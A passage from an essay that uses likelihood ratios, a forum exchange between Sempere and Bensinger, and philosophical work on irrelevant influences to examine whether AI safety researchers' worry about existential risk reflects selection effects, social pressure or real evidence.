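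For alignment, rejected applicants are probably a better outside group than machine-learning researchers, because they are more likely to follow the same news about AI risk. Entrants and rejected applicants should answer the survey in the same week, because a major result announced between their answers could look like an effect of the work. Even then, the effects of the news and the work can't always be separated. Someone who has spent a year testing AI systems for dangerous abilities may find a new result more alarming than an outsider does. The comparison would count that extra alarm as an effect of the work, which seems right, although it took both the work and the news to produce it.

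## What the answer would tell an outsider about the risk

A panel study that traced most of the gap to selection at entry would not show that the field's opinion is worthless, and one that traced most of it to belief change would not show that the field was right to worry. Some outsiders would still draw these conclusions.

The reason is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a piece of evidence multiplies someone's odds. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Say a street is wet on 90% of mornings after a rainy night, and on 30% of other mornings because of the neighbours' sprinklers. A wet street then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of rain. Someone who thought rain as likely as not, at odds of 1:1, should move to 3:1, or 75%. But if the council washes the street every morning, it will be wet whatever the weather,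 so the ratio is 1 and a wet street is no evidence for or against rain.

For AI, a "serious" risk here means that someone who fully understood the situation would put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%, and "not serious" means that person would put it at 1%. An outsider who thinks the two cases equally likely has a p(doom) of 10.5%. Evidence about the field changes how likely each case seems, so even proof that the risk is serious would only raise this outsider's p(doom) to 20%.

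### If the field selects for worry

If people join the field only after the arguments have persuaded them, every member will be worried whether or not the risk is serious. Their agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it isn't evidence either way, however many members there are. A forum post called *In group "consensus" could just be selection effects* raises this concern about AI safety and related causes. Its writer thinks people in effective altruism don't appreciate how qualitative the arguments are, and that this is dangerous in combination with selection. That seems right, because outsiders can check a calculation themselves but are more tempted to judge a qualitative argument by how many people it has convinced.

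A ratio of 1 also means that selection is no evidence of safety. Someone who learns that the field selects for worry should lower their p(doom) only if they had raised it because alignment researchers agree with one another.

It would be more informative to know how many of the people who examined the arguments found them persuasive. Imagine that each careful reader has a 30% chance of coming away persuaded if the risk is serious, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Twenty people read the arguments and six come away persuaded. Each of the six contributes a factor of 1.5 (30 ÷ 20), and each of the other 14 contributes 0.875 (70 ÷ 80), so the ratio is:

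1.5⁶ × 0.875¹⁴ ≈ 1.8

This would raise the outsider's p(doom) from 10.5% to about 13%. An outsider who met only the six and forgot the others would get a ratio of more than 11. The result is also sensitive to the number of people persuaded. With five, the ratio would be almost exactly 1, and with four it would be 0.6, which is weak evidence that the risk is not serious.

The assumed percentages matter even more than the count. Another outsider might expect a sound case for such a grave danger to persuade 60% of careful readers. The same six out of twenty would then give a ratio of about 0.04, which is strong evidence against a serious risk. Herd and Arepo's dispute is partly about how many readers a sound case would persuade. Herd thinks that most people who dismiss the danger misunderstand the debate, so he would presumably expect even a sound case to fail with many readers. Anyone who expects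 good arguments to persuade most people should treat the readers who quietly went back to their usual work as stronger evidence against the risk.

Even if only worried people join the field, whether they stay worried can be evidence about the risk. Suppose ten worried people join. If the risk isn't serious, each has a 30% chance of finding that out within five years and no longer being worried. If it is serious, each has a 10% chance of losing their worry anyway. All ten still being worried after five years is then (0.9 ÷ 0.7)¹⁰, or about 12, times as likely if the risk is serious. This is a version of Herd's argument from the field's continued pessimism, and it has the same weakness. If people who stop worrying leave and the survey misses them, everyone it reaches will be worried whether or not the risk is serious, and the ratio goes back to 1. The 30% may also be too high for people whose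 salaries and friendships depend on the field.

### If the work changes minds

Now take ten people who join unconvinced, perhaps because they like the technical problems. Each has a 40% chance of becoming worried if the risk is serious and a 20% chance if it isn't. Four of them become worried. Each of the four contributes a factor of 2, and each of the other six contributes 0.75, so the ratio is:

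2⁴ × 0.75⁶ ≈ 2.8

That would raise the outsider's p(doom) to about 15%. But the calculation assumes that the newcomers are responding to something that depends on whether the risk is serious. If instead 40% would adopt their colleagues' worry whether or not it is, the ratio is 1, even though the change in belief measured in the study would be the same.

A mixture of the two is more realistic, and it can reverse the result. Suppose colleagues win over a quarter of newcomers whatever the facts are, and the evidence then convinces 40% of the rest if the risk is serious or 20% if it isn't. On average, 5.5 of the ten would become worried if the risk is serious and 4 if it isn't, so the ratio for four converts falls to about 0.6. Outsiders therefore can't interpret the number of converts without some idea of how many the social setting would produce on its own.

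Researchers could roughly estimate how much colleagues influence newcomers' views of the risk by comparing newcomers who have very worried mentors with similar newcomers who have calmer ones. If both groups see the same results but each drifts towards its mentors' estimates, colleagues probably explain much of the change. Asking the newcomers why they changed their minds would help less, since the philosophers of religion De Cruz studied attributed conversions in both directions to arguments.

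All these calculations also treat people as independent witnesses, because they multiply in a separate factor for each person. People who have read the same arguments aren't independent. If a popular book contains a mistake that is hard to spot, it may mislead most of its readers in the same way, and the hundredth reader's agreement adds very little to the first ninety-nine. A standard formula gives a sense of how much this matters. If the correlation between any two people's verdicts is 0.2, the twenty readers in the earlier example are worth about four independent ones:

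20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 4.2

The ratio of 1.8 then shrinks to roughly 1.1. With the same correlation, a thousand readers would provide only as much evidence as five independent ones. If the field doubles in size because more people read the same list, outsiders therefore gain almost no new evidence. A few people who became worried for different reasons, such as an unexpected result in their own experiments, could provide more evidence than hundreds of such readers.

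### Are the arguments themselves selected?

Selection can also affect which arguments exist. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, gave this as one of his main reasons for distrusting estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He thought that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing and spreading arguments for the danger, and that no community had put as much effort into finding arguments against it. He still thought the risk was important and put it at around 10%.

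Sempere quoted an unnamed member of his forecasting group who compared the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so even a fair-minded newcomer will find that the defenders have an answer to everything. Like Arepo, the forecaster thought that people who find the case for AI risk unconvincing rarely stay to argue about it. If pressed, they would probably give weak reasons that have good published rebuttals, but they might build a much stronger case after years of work. The forecaster added that this doesn't show the worry about AI is wrong, because defenders of evolution had also built up long lists of answers to creationists.

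The main reply in the comments came from someone who worked in research communications at MIRI, apparently Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk. He thought Sempere was making too much of a real but minor effect. He said people in effective altruism and the rationalist community look for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do. He also thought the debate was old enough that most of the important points on both sides had already been raised. Even if people put ten times as much effort into finding reasons to worry as into finding reasons not to, he argued, the imbalance would matter less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth, and readers could judge the arguments for themselves.

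Sempere answered that Bensinger worked at MIRI, while nobody worked at a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" explaining why MIRI was wrong. Bensinger pointed to a list he had published of reasons to worry less about AI. Another commenter, Sphor, said that one such post counted for little compared with everything MIRI had written about the danger. Bensinger objected that this reasoning lets a critic dismiss anybody, because the critic can accuse people who publish mostly arguments for doom of hiding the other side, and people who publish as many arguments for hope of not really believing in doom. There would also be many arguments for AI risk if the arguments were correct and people accepted them for that reason.

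Sempere didn't think anyone had to be hiding anything. He said no conspiracy is needed to explain why there are many medieval proofs of God.

Bensinger and Sempere can both be right. There will probably be many published arguments for the risk whether or not it is serious, because worried people have a strong motive to write and others have little. Someone who put the probability of many arguments at 90% if the risk is serious and 75% if it isn't would get a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The number of arguments is therefore weak evidence, and an outsider has to look at how good they are. Sempere said that experimental results, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still change his mind, but that vague arguments would sway him much less than if he thought he was seeing a fair sample.

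Bensinger also challenged the idea that incentives favour pessimism. He said that MIRI developed among technology enthusiasts, when Yudkowsky still wanted superintelligence quickly. By his account, its first big donor, Peter Thiel, liked its optimism but stopped supporting it within a few years, when he decided it was too gloomy. It is harder to attribute a conclusion to money when it drives a donor away. But this is evidence about MIRI's early years, and people who join now enter a different setting. Bensinger himself thought that by 2023, funders and leaders in effective altruism were worried enough to create financial and social incentives to look similarly worried, ideally by giving a medium-sized probability of catastrophe. He thought machine learning had the opposite incentives and mattered more because it was a much larger field. So machine learning researchers, as a comparison group,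 may be no more neutral about the risk than alignment researchers, as with the choice of career.

Sempere's post also discussed people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field works, and then become more worried. He observed that taking people out of their usual surroundings makes them more likely to adopt unusual beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are true. If this works equally well for true and false beliefs, it has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the worry it produces is not evidence about the risk. Bensinger granted that some social pressure exists, but thought there was more pressure in the other direction outside these communities. At first he found it hard to take the idea of AI killing everyone seriously because it sounded like science fiction, and having people to discuss it with helped him think about it. Both men may be describing the same kind of move, which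 could free some people from pressure to dismiss the risk and put others under pressure to worry about it.

One commenter, who worked at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found the arguments of very worried experts persuasive but lowered the resulting estimate because of concerns like Sempere's, ending up near 5%. They also noted that if outsiders routinely discount experts' numbers, experts who want outsiders to end up at the right number have a reason to exaggerate.

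### A researcher who learns that the field selected her

The same question arises for people inside the field. An alignment researcher with a p(doom) of 25% might learn that her first fellowship had preferred applicants who were already worried. Philosophers discuss similar cases as "irrelevant influences", things that affect what someone believes but have no bearing on whether it is true.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) starts from a story the philosopher G. A. Cohen told about himself. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, whose truth depends on how the world is. Harvard philosophers tended to reject it, although both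 groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and was disturbed to think he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

The researcher's case differs from Cohen's because Oxford seems to have influenced his belief, whereas the fellowship chose her for a belief she already had. The fellowship's preference can't have caused her worry, so learning about it gives her no new reason to doubt how she became worried. But it does affect how she should treat her colleagues' agreement. If she arrived at 20% and rose to 25% only because everyone around her seemed to agree, she should go back to 20%.

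If she learned instead that the field attracts people who are easily persuaded by long arguments, she would be closer to Cohen's position, because that trait may have helped produce her belief.

The philosopher Roger White, whose view Vavova disputes, doubts that learning where a belief came from is enough to undermine it. When such a discovery is troubling, he thinks the cause is something else, such as disagreement with intelligent people. He tests this with a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but if it had, they would have rejected the distinction. White agrees that Cohen should still worry, but he thinks this is because of what those hypothetical students would believe. On his view, the researcher should consider the people who disagree with her rather than her own selection into the field. They include machine-learning researchers, and perhaps readers who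 gave up on the subject after one evening. Those readers never published an opinion, but they exist, so their disagreement is easier to take seriously than that of the hypothetical students.

Vavova replies that there can be a problem even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator brainwashed everyone, the lack of dissent would be no comfort. Similarly, if almost everyone who studied AI risk had the same bias, a researcher would have no reason to be reassured by finding no informed critics.

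Miriam Schoenfield, again as Vavova describes her, defends the view that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one reasonable conclusion. If two people judge evidence by different but reasonable standards, neither needs to worry that a different upbringing would have led them to the other's conclusion. This may fit disagreements about AI. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments, while the sceptics gave more to the fact that the world usually changes slowly. If both approaches are reasonable, the researcher can keep her 25%. But Schoenfield thinks Cohen still had reason to worry, because his history might show that he had broken his own standards. The researcher should therefore check whether she has been consistent, for example by asking whether she would have accepted an equally long and speculative argument that AI will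 be safe.

Vavova proposes that people should become less confident when they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason can't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers, yet which one a student attended seemed to determine what they believed. At least one group had to be wrong, and he had no independent reason to think it was the Harvard students, so he had to become less confident. He couldn't reply that the distinction was sound and that Oxford must therefore have taught him better. But if he had known that Harvard's professors were unusually charismatic and Oxford's were dull, he might reasonably have suspected that the Harvard students had been unduly influenced.

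An AI researcher could be in Cohen's position if she had chosen between two equally good laboratories because she preferred one of the cities. Suppose students at her laboratory typically come to put the risk at 30%, and students at the other put it at 5%. She can't dismiss the lower estimate by saying that the danger is real and the other students have missed it. She could reasonably give her own laboratory's estimate more weight if its students could experiment on more capable AI systems, because she can recognise that advantage without assuming anything about the risk.

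Vavova imagines an experiment to show how someone should react to a possible bias. People watch a video, then read data about whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, and find the data convincing. The experimenters then reveal that the video contained hidden cues for half of them, and that everyone who saw the cues was convinced. A participant can't conclude that she was in the other half just because the data were good. The experimenter might also have come under some hidden influence at some point, but has no particular reason to think so and needn't worry.

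Vavova puts the chance that the participant saw the cues at 50%. It should be higher unless everyone who didn't see them was convinced too, because being convinced is evidence of having seen them. The same reasoning applies to a reading list. Suppose a newcomer's p(doom) rises from 10% to 30% after an introductory course, and she then learns that half the students got a slanted list that persuades everybody, while the fair list persuades one student in four. On average, four of every five persuaded students had the slanted list, so there is an 80% chance that she did. She should go back to 10% if she had the slanted list, since it would have persuaded her regardless, and stay at 30% if she had the fair one. Her estimate should now be 14% (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30), which removes 16 of the 20 points the course added.

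Real researchers rarely learn anything so precise. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up, and argues that the discovery can still give someone a practical reason to act. An alignment researcher might sensibly reread the best critics, or ask a friend outside the field to look for gaps in her reasoning.

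Vavova rejects a stricter rule, which would require people to lose confidence whenever they lacked independent reason to think they were not mistaken. Nobody could meet that standard for all their beliefs at once, so it would lead to doubt about nearly everything. It would be hard to meet for AI risk because nobody has a record of correctly predicting whether advanced AI ends in catastrophe. The rule would therefore count against confident sceptics as much as against worried researchers. Vavova's more modest rule allows the researcher to keep her 25% estimate until she finds a specific reason for doubt. But that rule is about when people should revise their own beliefs. A legislator deciding whether to adopt the estimate needs a positive reason to trust it, and a lack of evidence that the researcher is biased doesn't provide one.
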